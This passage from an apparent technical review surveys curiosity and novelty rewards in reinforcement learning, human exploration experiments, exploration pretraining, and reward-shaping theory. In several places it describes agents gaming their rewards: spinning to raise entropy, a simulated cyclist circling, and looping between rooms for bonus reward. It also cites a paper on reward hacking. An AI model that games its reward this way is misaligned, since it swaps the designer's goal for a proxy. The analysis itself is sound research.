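The same data allow a rough test of the fidelity standard. If the designer cares about points, entropy correctly ranks 18 of the 21 pairs of agents in *Breakout*, where progress produces new screens, but only 12 of 21 in *Seaquest*, and half of those 12 involve the idle agent. Empowerment can be just as misleading. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the highest empowerment was trained on ICM alone and scored nothing.

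The results for information gain also depend on the formula. When Matusch and colleagues counted every repeat of a transition as new evidence, information gain correlated at −0.44 with task reward and −0.36 with human similarity. They preferred to count each transition once, because these games are nearly deterministic and repeats provide little new information. Two other simple formulas gave results close to those of the preferred one, so the negative correlations may be due to a poor formula.

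Even a solid correlation might not hold once agents are trained to increase the measure. It describes differences among agents trained for other objectives, whereas an agent rewarded for entropy would look for the easiest way to increase it. In *Minecraft*, the random agent had the highest entropy, probably because turning the camera at random produces many different images. An agent rewarded for entropy could therefore learn to spin on the spot.

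### Novelty and surprise in people

The recordings don't show what the human players were trying to do, and Matusch and colleagues did not know what instructions the players had received. Psychologists can control the instructions and build environments in which different intrinsic rewards lead to different choices.

Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, use a kitchen to illustrate the difference between two such rewards, novelty and surprise. If your roommate has sent the fridge away for repair, the empty space is novel whether or not you knew about the repair, but it is surprising only if you didn't. Novelty depends on how rarely you have seen something. They defined the novelty of a state as $-\log p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is roughly the state's share of all visits so far. Surprise depends on how unlikely something seemed given what came before, so it is calculated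 from $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability of the next state given the current state and action.

Twelve people searched for a goal picture by clicking on one of four disks under each picture they saw. Seven pictures formed a path to the goal, and three were traps that led back to the start. The participants needed 118 clicks on average to reach the goal, with no indication of whether they were getting closer. Random clicking would have taken about 10,000. A novelty-seeking model predicted 51 percent of their choices in this first search, compared with 46 percent for the best surprise-seeking model and 25 percent for guessing.

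After five searches, Xu and colleagues secretly swapped two of the pictures. People adapted quickly, and the model could match this only if surprise sped up its learning, by a factor of more than eight for the most surprising events. In this account, novelty attracts people, while surprise leads them to revise what they know. A curiosity reward uses surprise to attract the agent, so it describes these participants poorly.

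The maze could not show whether seeking novelty is a good strategy, because the rarest pictures were nearest the goal. Like the corridor with the coin, it rewarded anyone who went to the places they had visited least.

### Searching where there is nothing to find

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a maze in which novelty could draw people away from the goal. Six pictures formed the path to the goal and two were traps. Choosing one of the three disks under the fourth picture led to one of 50 other pictures at random. From each of these, two disks led to another random picture, and the third always led back to the path. This part of the maze resembles the televisions that distract curious agents, with the 50 pictures as channels and the participant deciding when to switch.

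The participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach any goal five times. They always reached the same one, because the chance of reaching another was about one in a hundred million. Modirshanechi and colleagues varied the value of that goal between participants. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 had a goal worth 2 francs, 19 had one worth 3, and 17 had one worth 4.

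People who had found less money searched longer and spent more time among the random pictures. In the 2-franc group, searches did not get shorter between the second round and the fifth. They had good reason to keep looking, since they knew better goals existed and could not know how unlikely they were to reach them. But they kept returning to a part of the maze that had led nowhere. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring there, even though they had nothing better to find.

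Afterwards, 30 of the 57 participants drew the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal, and at least three quarters drew any given link correctly, so forgetting the way is not an obvious explanation.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four versions of one learning model to the choices. All four learned from the money. One also sought novelty, one surprise and one information gain, while the fourth had no intrinsic reward. They fitted each version to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty version best explained the choices of most participants and ranked first in all three groups, with information gain second overall. An agent that seeks information gain loses interest in the random pictures once it has learned that they are random, but the participants did not lose interest.

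The novelty model predicted just over 40 percent of choices in the first round and just over 60 percent in the fifth, when guessing would have been right a third of the time. It had 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of the data rather than a theory of how people think. Its reward depends on a picture's share of all visits, so a picture that always makes up 2 percent of them keeps giving a reward of $-\log 0.02 = 3.9$, however familiar it becomes. A count-based bonus of the kind used in machines, such as $1/\sqrt{n}$, would shrink as the number of visits $n$ grew. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect other measures of rarity to give the same result, but they did not compare these two kinds of reward.

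A preference for novelty can cost people money in much simpler settings. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which a familiar option paid off half the time. Based on their experience, people could expect a new option to pay off only a fifth of the time, but they chose it in more than 40 percent of trials.

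### People who notice their own progress

Other experiments suggest that people handle randomness better. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, asked 382 people to guess which food various cartoon monsters liked. Three families of monsters followed rules of increasing difficulty, and a fourth had random preferences. The participants chose freely among the families for 250 turns.

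People who could play as they liked spent 23 percent of their turns on the random family, slightly less than an even split would give. Those who were told to learn as much as possible and expected a test spent 37 percent. Trying to learn therefore led people to spend more turns on the one family they could learn nothing from, perhaps because their many mistakes made it seem to need the most work.

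Ten and colleagues modeled the appeal of each family as

$$U = w_{PC}\cdot PC + w_{LP}\cdot LP$$

where $PC$ is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family, $LP$ is the change in that share within those turns, and the two weights differ from person to person. For over 70 percent of participants, this model fitted better than one with only $PC$ or only $LP$. Among people drawn mainly to difficulty, 35 percent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 64 percent of those drawn mainly to progress. This is the human counterpart of rewarding an agent for improvement instead of error, and it had the intended benefit.

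Novelty and learning progress can also guide exploration together. Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer with a sequence of events while they were getting better at predicting it, and that both expected progress and novelty influenced what they chose next (*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*). Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found that 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game preferred activities that offered more novelty and more learning progress (*Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*).

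The experiments may disagree about randomness because they presented it differently. The random part of the picture maze was full of pictures that people had rarely seen. The random monsters looked much like the others, so people made mistakes about them but saw little that was new. If so, new sights hold people's attention, rather than unpredictability in itself. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* gives some support for this. It separated how new an option looked from how uncertain its contents were, and found that newness alone increased young children's exploration.

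### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

In all these experiments, people had a task or only a few things to choose from. Crafter, the survival game with a list of achievements, allows a more open comparison. Du and Kosoy (2023) first presented the project in a workshop paper, *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, and Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*. In the study, 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes without a score or a stated goal. The researchers also trained agents for a million steps, each on one of three rewards: NovelD, the entropy-based bonus APT, or the achievements.

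Adults explored further than the agents trained on either bonus, although each adult took only about 2,700 actions. Children did about as well as the NovelD agents but covered more of the map.

Lidayan and colleagues computed entropy, information gain and empowerment for every player. Adults with higher values on any of the three had unlocked more achievements. Among children, this held for entropy and empowerment but not for information gain, perhaps because children tried many actions that had no effect. The information gain result is fragile, because Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) reported no significant link for either group in another version of the paper with the same numbers of adults and children.

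Some of the agreement comes from the definition of a state, which combined what the player faced, what the player carried and any recent gain in health, food, water or energy. Making a new tool changes what the player carries, so unlocking an achievement often creates a new state and raises entropy. Total empowerment is a sum over states, so it also tends to grow as a player reaches more of them. A skilled player would therefore score high on both measures even without being motivated by either.

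The agents provide a rare test of whether rewarding a measure during training increases it. APT agents were rewarded for entropy, yet they ended up with less of it than the other trained agents, including those rewarded for achievements. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that APT estimated entropy from everything the agent could see, so the agent could earn reward from meaningless variety in the landscape. The measurement used compact states that left that variety out, so the entropy it measured was different from the entropy APT rewarded.

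### From human behavior to a reward for machines

A reward can fit people's choices without being what motivates them. In Crafter, Lidayan and colleagues also recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyze, those who more often stated a goal, such as getting stone, unlocked more achievements per game (correlation 0.80). The sample is tiny, and keen players may just talk more about goals. But a child who sets out to make a pickaxe will see new things and gain control along the way, so in the data they would appear to be seeking novelty or empowerment.

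Even if people pursue novelty, the same reward may work poorly for a machine. The optimal reward depends on the learner, and people have knowledge that an untrained agent lacks. They recognize a tree or a skeleton and can guess what to do about it, which may protect them from many distractions. Copying human exploration would also mean copying its mistakes, such as the searches of people who had already found their 4 francs. A designer might accept those mistakes in an agent meant to imitate a human player convincingly, but not in one meant to explore efficiently.

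Human data are more useful as a source of candidate rewards to test. In Crafter, entropy rose quickly and then leveled off, while empowerment kept growing. Lidayan and colleagues therefore propose rewarding agents for variety early and for control later. They did not train an agent on empowerment, because calculating it at that scale takes too much compute, so their experiment did not test the proposal.

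## Exploring first and learning a task afterwards

Most of the studies so far judged curious agents by what they did while exploring. A designer may also want exploration to prepare an agent for tasks that nobody has specified yet. This was the wider goal of the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, who hoped to use the many environments without a task reward to help with the few that have one.

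### A policy, a data set and a model

Training without a task reward, or *pretraining*, can produce a policy, a data set of everything the agent saw and did, and a model that predicts what follows from each action. In the corridor with the pit, the policy leads the agent straight into the pit. The data set is more useful because the designer can mark every arrival in cell 10 with −10, and a learning algorithm can then use it to train the agent to stop at cell 9. A model of the corridor can be used the same way, and can also predict the results of sequences of steps that the agent never took. If cell 10 holds a coin instead, the designer changes the mark to 1 and reuses the same data or model.

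Researchers test each product of exploration differently. They can run a policy unchanged and record its score, as in the Atari studies, or train it further on a task and compare it with an agent that starts from scratch. They can add task rewards to a data set and train a new agent on it. They could also measure how varied the data are, but Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, point out that a general measure of variety is hard to find. They can test a model by training a new policy inside it and then running that policy in the real environment.

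Researchers often call the result *zero-shot* if the agent has not practiced the task in the real environment. The term suggests that the agent never received a task reward, which is often wrong. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, the paper that introduced Plan2Explore, a zero-shot test works as follows:

1. The designer supplies the task's reward function, and the program uses it to label the stored steps.
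2. A network learns to predict this reward from the states of the world model.
3. A new policy trains on sequences that the model imagines, with the predicted task reward as its goal.
4. The new policy acts in the real environment, and the experimenters record its score.

A high score shows that the agent explored the parts of the environment that matter for the task. The policy that earned the score learned from the task reward, so the score does not show that curiosity taught the agent to do the task.

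When the agent explores first and learns the task afterwards, the bonus only has to lead it to informative experience, because the task reward will favor good behavior later. But the agent must fall into a pit at least once before the data can show that the pit is there. This is harmless in a simulator but not with a real robot, and Laskin and colleagues warn that agents trained this way could damage themselves or their surroundings.

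### Mario, Plan2Explore and a common benchmark

Burda and colleagues tested transfer in *Super Mario Bros.* They trained agents on curiosity in Level 1-1 and then moved them to another level, still with curiosity as the only reward. Level 1-2 has different enemies and a different layout but similar colors, and pretraining helped a lot there with both random and inverse-dynamics features. Level 1-3 has night colors, and pretraining helped less there and only with inverse-dynamics features. Because the whole agent moved to the new level, the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the policy and how much from the features. But the agents never received a task reward, so this is a cleaner test of curiosity than most later ones.

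Plan2Explore (2020) uses exploration to produce a data set and a world model rather than a policy, then trains a new policy inside that model for each task. The paper tested it on 20 simulated robot tasks with only images as input, and compared it with Dreamer, a learning algorithm that also trains its policy inside a world model but receives the task reward throughout. In zero-shot tests, Plan2Explore came close to Dreamer on many tasks and beat it at making a one-legged robot hop.

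In one experiment, a Dreamer agent gathered data while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward. The experimenters then used those data to train policies for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. These policies performed about as poorly as policies trained on data from random actions, while the data Plan2Explore gathered by exploring without a task worked well for all four tasks. Data from an agent that practices one skill may contain little that helps with another, even in the same body.

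Laskin and colleagues built the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) to compare methods on equal terms. It has twelve tasks for three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and an arm. Agents train on one of eight intrinsic rewards for up to 2 million steps and then on a task for 100,000 steps. They keep their networks, including the policy, but start the task with an empty data store, so URLB does not measure how useful the data collected during exploration is for learning the task.

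The best methods reached 40 to 70 percent of the score of an agent trained on the task for 2 million steps. When agents received exact positions and speeds instead of images, training from scratch often worked about as well as pretraining. In 9 of 18 comparisons, more pretraining either did not improve the later score or lowered it. Laskin and colleagues call this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods they tested, but do not explain it. One possible reason is that a policy can get worse as its bonus fades, as happened with RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

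A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported that an agent with a world model achieved near-optimal scores on the image version of the benchmark. The paper also identifies a weakness: the environment hardly changes between pretraining and the task. A model can therefore score well without being useful anywhere else.

### Twenty-four rewards in one learner

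These studies used different learning algorithms, so their results say little about which reward is best for building a model. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, put 24 intrinsic rewards into a common framework based on Dreamer. They sorted the rewards into three families:

- Nine *curiosity* rewards depend on a model's errors, uncertainty or progress. This family is broader than curiosity rewards in the usual sense and includes RND and Never Give Up.
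- Four *entropy* rewards, such as APT, favor observations unlike those the agent has stored.
- Eleven *competency* rewards favor actions or skills with clearly distinguishable results. Empowerment belongs here.

Keller and colleagues let the reward influence the model only through the data that the agent collected. They also tried three ways of training the model to represent observations. One version of Dreamer reconstructs each observation, another predicts a compressed form of the next one, and the third matches a compressed form of the current one.

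The zero-shot tests again relied on task rewards. One policy explored for the intrinsic reward while a separate policy trained in imagination on predicted task reward. Neither this second policy nor the reward predictor could affect the exploration or the model.

After a million steps of exploration, agents trained on many of the intrinsic rewards matched the task-supervised agent on 25 control tasks in which the agent received readings from the robot's joints. In Craftax-Classic, the survival game in which C-TeC had done well, the agent explored for 5 million steps and saw only images. The best result was 51 percent of the task-supervised score, and many entropy and competency rewards did no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to the game, where a player must combine resources over long sequences and cannot rely on regular physics. Images alone do not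 seem to explain it, because zero-shot transfer also worked well for a walking robot seen through a camera.

Results were more uneven in a simulated kitchen. The agents explored in an environment set up for moving a kettle, and the experimenters then tested other tasks. Agents that had explored with RND always succeeded with the microwave, but no reward led to an agent that could open the hinged cabinet. Only one of the 24 rewards led to any success with the bottom burner, at a rate of 20 percent.

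Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity combined with reconstruction works best overall. Their summary compares the four best rewards in each family by average rank on a scale from 0 to 100, where curiosity gets 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. This method favors larger families, since it picks the best four of nine curiosity rewards but takes all four entropy rewards. Curiosity also did well in the separate experiments, but part of its lead in the summary comes from this selection.

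### What 500,000 task steps can add

The agent improved most when it practiced the task after exploring. Keller and colleagues discarded the task policy and its reward predictor but kept the world model and the stored data. They trained new networks in imagination for 5,000 updates, then let the agent play Craftax-Classic for 500,000 steps with the task reward. The agent scored 15.8 when its model had been pretrained with Never Give Up, which rewards novelty both within an episode and over a lifetime. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of task steps.

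The studies differ in what they carry over from exploration, so their results measure different things.

| Test | What the agent keeps | Later training on the task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mario levels | The whole agent | None |
| Plan2Explore, zero-shot | World model and data | In imagination only |
| URLB | Policy and other networks | 100,000 real steps |
| Keller and colleagues, adaptation in Craftax | World model and data | In imagination, then 500,000 real steps |

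The adapted agent kept both the model and the data, so the score of 15.8 does not show how much each contributed. The stored data covers the last 500,000 steps of exploration, a tenth of the total.

An agent trained from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score, so Keller and colleagues report that pretraining made task practice 6.2 times as efficient. That figure leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. With those included, the pretrained agent used 5.5 million steps, compared with 3.1 million from scratch, so for a single task pretraining used more experience than it saved. With two tasks, the totals would be 6.0 and 6.2 million if the second task benefited as much as the first. The case for exploring first therefore depends on reusing the model, or on exploration steps being easier to collect than task practice.

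Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up did well because it adds a second memory to the world model's own, which helps in a game with long chains of achievements. Their adaptation makes this explanation less certain. The exploration policy learned from imagined sequences of 15 steps. The episodic part of the reward could compare a state only with earlier states in the same sequence, so it could not account for a visit to the same place hundreds of steps before.

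### Why simple rewards did well

Many bonuses are refinements of earlier ones. Keller and colleagues compared simple and more elaborate versions on three adaptation tests, using all three kinds of world model in each. The table shows the average gain over starting from scratch, as a percentage of the task-supervised score. MAX is a more elaborate way of measuring disagreement, and Proto-RL groups similar observations before it measures how unusual a new one is.

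| Simple reward | Gain | More elaborate versions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in the world model's own features | 17.7 | ICM | 12.8 |
| | | C-TeC | 0.8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8 | MAX | 18.0 |
| | | CIG | 10.7 |
| RND | 20.1 | Never Give Up | 23.8 |
| APT-style distance to neighbors | −1.7 | Proto-RL | 25.8 |

Keller and colleagues explain their results for the curiosity rewards by arguing that a good world model such as Dreamer's already compresses the pixels into useful features, so a further layer such as ICM's may add nothing and may lose information. The reward also affects the model only by changing where the agent goes, so a more refined formula helps only if it leads to better data.

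The tests left out conditions that favor some refinements, such as the worlds with a noisy television where CIG did best. Keller and colleagues also changed many of the methods to fit Dreamer, and they warn that differences in features and settings prevent them from blaming complexity alone for the poor results. For example, C-TeC's low result comes from a version that looks much further ahead than the one that led the earlier comparison in Craftax-Classic. That comparison also judged what the agent did while exploring, and a reward that produces skilled behavior may not produce good data for a model.

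### When practice in imagination hurts

If the world model is accurate, more practice inside it should help. Keller and colleagues compared 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates of this practice, averaging the results for seven of the best rewards. For the walking robot seen through a camera, more practice raised both the zero-shot score and the score after adaptation. In Craftax-Classic, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates raised the zero-shot score but lowered the score after adaptation. Going to 500,000 did not raise the zero-shot score further, and the score after adaptation fell much more.

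Their explanation is that the model predicts familiar situations well and unfamiliar ones badly. Suppose the exploring agent built many tables but hardly any furnaces. A policy that practices inside the resulting model can learn to build tables but gets little useful guidance about furnaces. The longer it practices, the more it sticks to the early part of the game. When it returns to the real game, it seldom tries the actions that would take it further, so it fails to collect the data that would correct the model.

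The networks with 5,000 and 50,000 updates started fresh on a finished model, while those with 500,000 had trained throughout the exploration, when the model was still changing. Some of the harm seen with 500,000 updates may come from training on those early versions of the model.

A policy may transfer better if its pretraining teaches it to adapt. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026), the agent attempts each practice goal over several episodes and remembers its earlier attempts, so it learns how to search for an unknown goal. A second agent looks for hard goals, and the first agent trains on those of medium difficulty, measured by how often it succeeds after it has had time to adapt. On new tasks in small grid worlds, the policy did better than learning from scratch, both immediately and after further training.

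This approach replaces the novelty bonus with self-set goals and gives the goal system full access to the state of the world during pretraining. It also depends on how goals are defined. By default, a goal was a particular count of each kind of object in the grid, which favors agents that change objects over ones that only walk around. Baker and colleagues had influenced their hide-and-seek agents in much the same way by choosing which properties of the boxes to count.

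### Language models as explorers

A language-model agent acts by running commands, clicking on web pages or using other software. It already knows a great deal from human text, so its skill at exploring may have little to do with any bonus. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current agents of this kind explore by chance and not out of curiosity. They would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

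1. It predicts how the environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the episode because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions from which it expects to learn.
4. It retains the improvement after the observations have left its context window, the limited amount of text that it can consider at once.

For open-ended work they add a fifth condition, that the agent decides for itself what to investigate.

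Several common techniques don't reward a model for learning about its environment. Making a model's output more random produces more varied actions but teaches the model nothing about its environment. Some training methods reward a model for text that it finds improbable, but that reward depends on the model's own output, not on the world. Some agents keep notes on past failures or a library of skills, which changes what they do later, but nothing in these systems scores predictions or directs the agent to where it could learn most.

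The strongest counterexample is learning within the context window. A model's predictions can improve as observations accumulate there, even though its weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can satisfy the first two conditions, but the agent still does not choose actions in order to learn, and it loses the improvement when the text leaves the window.

The argument is mainly about what counts as curiosity. The definition is narrow enough to exclude RND, which does not predict the effects of actions. But its conditions lead to useful tests. For example, if an agent acts in order to learn, it should prefer the more informative of two equally useful actions, and the preference should disappear when the experimenter removes the bonus.

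Amayuelas and colleagues give WorldLLM as an example that meets the first four conditions. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) built WorldLLM for a text game in which water makes plants grow and plants feed animals. One language model predicts the result of each action using written rules, and a second proposes better rules. A curious agent earns reward for results to which the first model assigns a low probability. The agent learned without a task reward to complete the game's whole sequence of steps, up to raising the largest animals.

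That agent was a small neural network, not a language model, and it received the game's state as symbols. The game also suited a reward for prediction error, because descriptions of the more advanced actions are longer and therefore harder to predict. A reward for learning progress led mostly to simple movements.

WorldLLM also shows that rules written from a curious agent's data can miss part of what the data contains. Without rules, the language model never had the right result among its three best guesses when something grew. With the rules, it did in 74 percent of cases for plants, 29 percent for large animals and 2 percent for small ones. When Levy and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on the same data, it succeeded in every test case. After a change in the game's wording, the rules no longer helped with growth, and fine-tuning helped only sometimes.

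One study comes close to training a language-model agent on novelty alone. Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, trained an agent to explore web applications without giving it a task. A step counts as novel if it makes the application run code that has not run before:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(t) > C(t-1) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

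Here $C(t)$ is the amount of code that has run by step $t$. The count does not reset when the agent returns to the start page, so the agent is never rewarded twice for the same code. This also gives some protection against a noisy TV, because a page that uses the same code to show random products earns the agent nothing after the first time.

Tian and colleagues trained their agent by imitation rather than trial and error. A general-purpose language model first explored 86 applications, and they cut off each episode after its last novel step. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the remaining 24,000 steps, while a smaller model compressed the agent's history into a short memory. Given 50 steps in each of ten new applications, the agent averaged 20.7 novel steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 20.9 with screenshots and a full history, but needed about 22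 times as much input. Two other agents of similar size averaged 8.4 and 5.9.

Tian and colleagues do not report how the 7-billion-parameter model explored before this training, so it is unclear how much the novelty signal contributed. Much of the agent's skill may come from the model it imitated, and some of the rest may come from the new memory. The test also counts only novel steps, which the training selected for. Tian and colleagues leave to future work whether such exploration helps an agent carry out a user's instructions afterwards. No published study yet appears to train a language-model agent by reinforcement learning on novelty alone and then test it on tasks.

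## What theory supports and how each standard judges the results

An agent that explores before it is given a task cannot learn which outcomes the task will reward. Theorists have proved that some bonuses leave the best policy for a task unchanged, and that exploration can gather enough data for any task. They have not proved that an agent trained on curiosity alone will do what its designer wants, and they cannot prove this without assuming something about the task.

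### One policy for two opposite tasks

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the average return of a policy $\pi$ under a reward $R$ as

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Suppose $R$ is the task reward and training never uses it. The policy then does not depend on $R$, and neither do the visit counts. Now let another designer want the exact opposite, so that the task reward is $-R$. Training produces the same policy, and its score is

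$$J_{-R}(\pi) = -J_R(\pi)$$

A good score on one task is therefore an equally bad score on the task with the opposite goal. In the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, curious agents with inverse-dynamics features beat random play in 75 percent of 48 Atari games. If the goal had been to score as few points as possible in every game, the same agents would have beaten random play in at most 25 percent.

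The competence of a curiosity-driven agent depends on how its world and task fit together. Curiosity makes the agent seek certain events, and it looks skilled if the task happens to reward them. If a task and its opposite, which reverses the sign of every score, are equally likely, every policy has an average score of zero. No intrinsic reward is then better than any other without an assumption about which tasks are more likely.

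Curiosity probably does so well in Atari games because people build games in which progress earns points. Nobody sets the reversed tasks, such as leaving every brick in place. But this is an assumption about people and their games, so it gives no assurance that curiosity will do well in a new environment built for another purpose.

The argument applies to agents that receive the end-of-episode signal, as long as the game ends at the same moments under both tasks. It does not apply to studies that use the score to choose settings or decide when to stop training, because those choices would change if the sign of the score were reversed.

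### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

When a designer adds a bonus to the task reward, the agent can learn what the task is, but the bonus may draw it away from the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that rules this out. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and the bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

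$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In lecture slides of the same title, Klassen (2016) illustrates the formula with a bicycle on a short track. Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 100, and rewards are not discounted. One version adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right. The other assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to successive positions.

| Move | Task reward | With plain bonus | With potential-based bonus |
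|---|---|---|---|
| One step right | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Both together | −2 | 1 | −2 |

Both bonuses encourage the agent to move right. With the plain bonus, the agent earns 1 each time it goes back and forth, and since it can do this forever, it eventually earns more than the reward for reaching the goal. The potential-based bonus subtracts on the return step what it added on the way out, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid the goal.

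The same cancellation happens over any path. For every policy, the return from a state $s$ changes by $-\Phi(s)$, which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and optimal and near-optimal policies remain so. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the bonus has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with $\Phi$ as its estimate of how good each state is, an estimate that experience can then correct.

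Without a task reward, a fixed potential-based bonus gives every policy the same return, so an agent can't learn from it which policies are better. The random bonus of Mahankali and colleagues would have had the same effect if its network had stayed fixed. An agent can learn from a curiosity reward alone only because that reward gives some policies higher returns than others. When it is added to a task reward, it can therefore also make a policy that is worse at the task earn a higher total return.

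Ordinary bonuses lack the guarantee because they are never negative, so reward earned in a loop is never subtracted. A curiosity-driven agent can therefore keep earning reward by repeating any loop with an unpredictable step, as one did by going back and forth between two rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Count-based bonuses also reward loops, but they shrink with each visit. After 10,000 visits, a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ is down to 0.01, which matters little if the task reward is much larger. A recent review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also warns that uncorrected novelty bonuses can lead agents to favor novelty over finishing the task.

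Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without the potential-based form may change the best policy in some environment. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, proved that every non-trivial environment has bonuses without this form that leave the best policy unchanged. However, a designer who cannot examine the environment in advance does not know which ones they are.

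### What information is worth

A potential that depends only on the current physical state cannot reward an agent for what it has learned. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends potentials to cover learning by including the agent's knowledge in its state. Each state is a pair $\langle s, h_t\rangle$, where $s$ is the physical situation and $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed up to time $t$. A decision process with these states is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. The paper is theoretical and predates the Crafter study of adults and children.

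Let $\bar V^*$ be the average task return of an agent that explores as well as possible, given its initial beliefs about which worlds are likely. This value has two parts:

$$\bar V^*(\langle s,h_t\rangle) = \underbrace{\bar V^*(\langle s,h_t\rangle) - \bar V^*(\langle s,h_0\rangle)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{\bar V^*(\langle s,h_0\rangle)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

The *value of opportunity* is the return the agent could expect from its present position if it had learned nothing since the start. The *value of information* is how much its experience changes that expected return. An agent near a known goal has a high value of opportunity, and an agent that has searched half of a maze has a high value of information.

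In the main example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that provides 21 units of food per step. There is a 10 percent chance that a nearby bush provides 150 units per step; otherwise it provides nothing. Moving between the plants uses up 5 units, and the discount factor is 0.95. Staying on the weed is worth $21/0.05 = 420$. A caterpillar that checks the bush and returns if it is empty can expect 600.

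Many common learning algorithms would miss this because they compare fixed policies under current beliefs and ignore what they could learn along the way. Living on the bush regardless of what it contains is worth only 280, so such an algorithm stays on the weed and never finds out what the bush holds. A bonus for trying the bush can make up for this, which agrees with Sorg and colleagues' finding that a bonus helps by compensating for a limitation in the agent.

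Lidayan and colleagues classify bonuses by the part of the value they approximate. Prediction error, visit counts and information gain approximate the value of information. Berseth and colleagues' reward for avoiding surprise approximates the value of opportunity, because it marks unpredictable situations as dangerous. A bonus fails when it approximates its part of the value poorly. Random television pictures cause large prediction errors, but knowing them does not help the agent earn task reward, so their value of information is zero. A television with endless new channels would mislead an agent trained with RND in the same way, and one with complicated but learnable programs would mislead an agent rewarded for information gain.

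The value of information therefore depends on the task, or at least on which tasks are likely. An intrinsic reward by definition does not depend on the task, so it can only approximate that value.

### Bonuses that run out

With knowledge included in the state, the potential can depend on the whole history:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

Lidayan and colleagues proved two results about such bonuses. The first applies to systems that search for good learning algorithms, just as the optimal reward problem is a search for good rewards. In these systems, a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best algorithm unchanged if and only if it has this form.

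The second concerns an ordinary agent that learns a policy for a task. It requires a potential that never decreases during training and never exceeds some limit. Over an episode of $N$ steps that starts at time $t$, the bonuses add up to

$$\gamma^N \phi(h_{t+N}) - \phi(h_t)$$

The agent's behavior in this episode can affect only the first term. Since the potential keeps rising but has an upper limit, it must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on no policy can gain more than a tiny amount from the bonus. The policy with the highest combined return is then nearly the best one for the task. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, the program has to give the agent the rest of that episode's bonuses at once.

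One of their experiments used 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried, and the discount factor was 0.9. After the agent has tried $n$ different levers, a new one earns a bonus of $0.9(n+1) - n = 0.9 - 0.1n$, while an old one earns $0.9n - n = -0.1n$. A new lever always earns 0.9 more than an old one, but trying it lowers every later bonus by 0.1, and once discounted, these losses add up to exactly 0.9. An agent that foresaw them would gain nothing by trying new levers for the bonus. The learning algorithm did not keep track of which levers it had tried, so presumably it could not foresee them. It tried more levers than it would have without the bonus and still settled on the right one. An agent with an ordinary bonus for varied behavior kept switching between the right lever and others.

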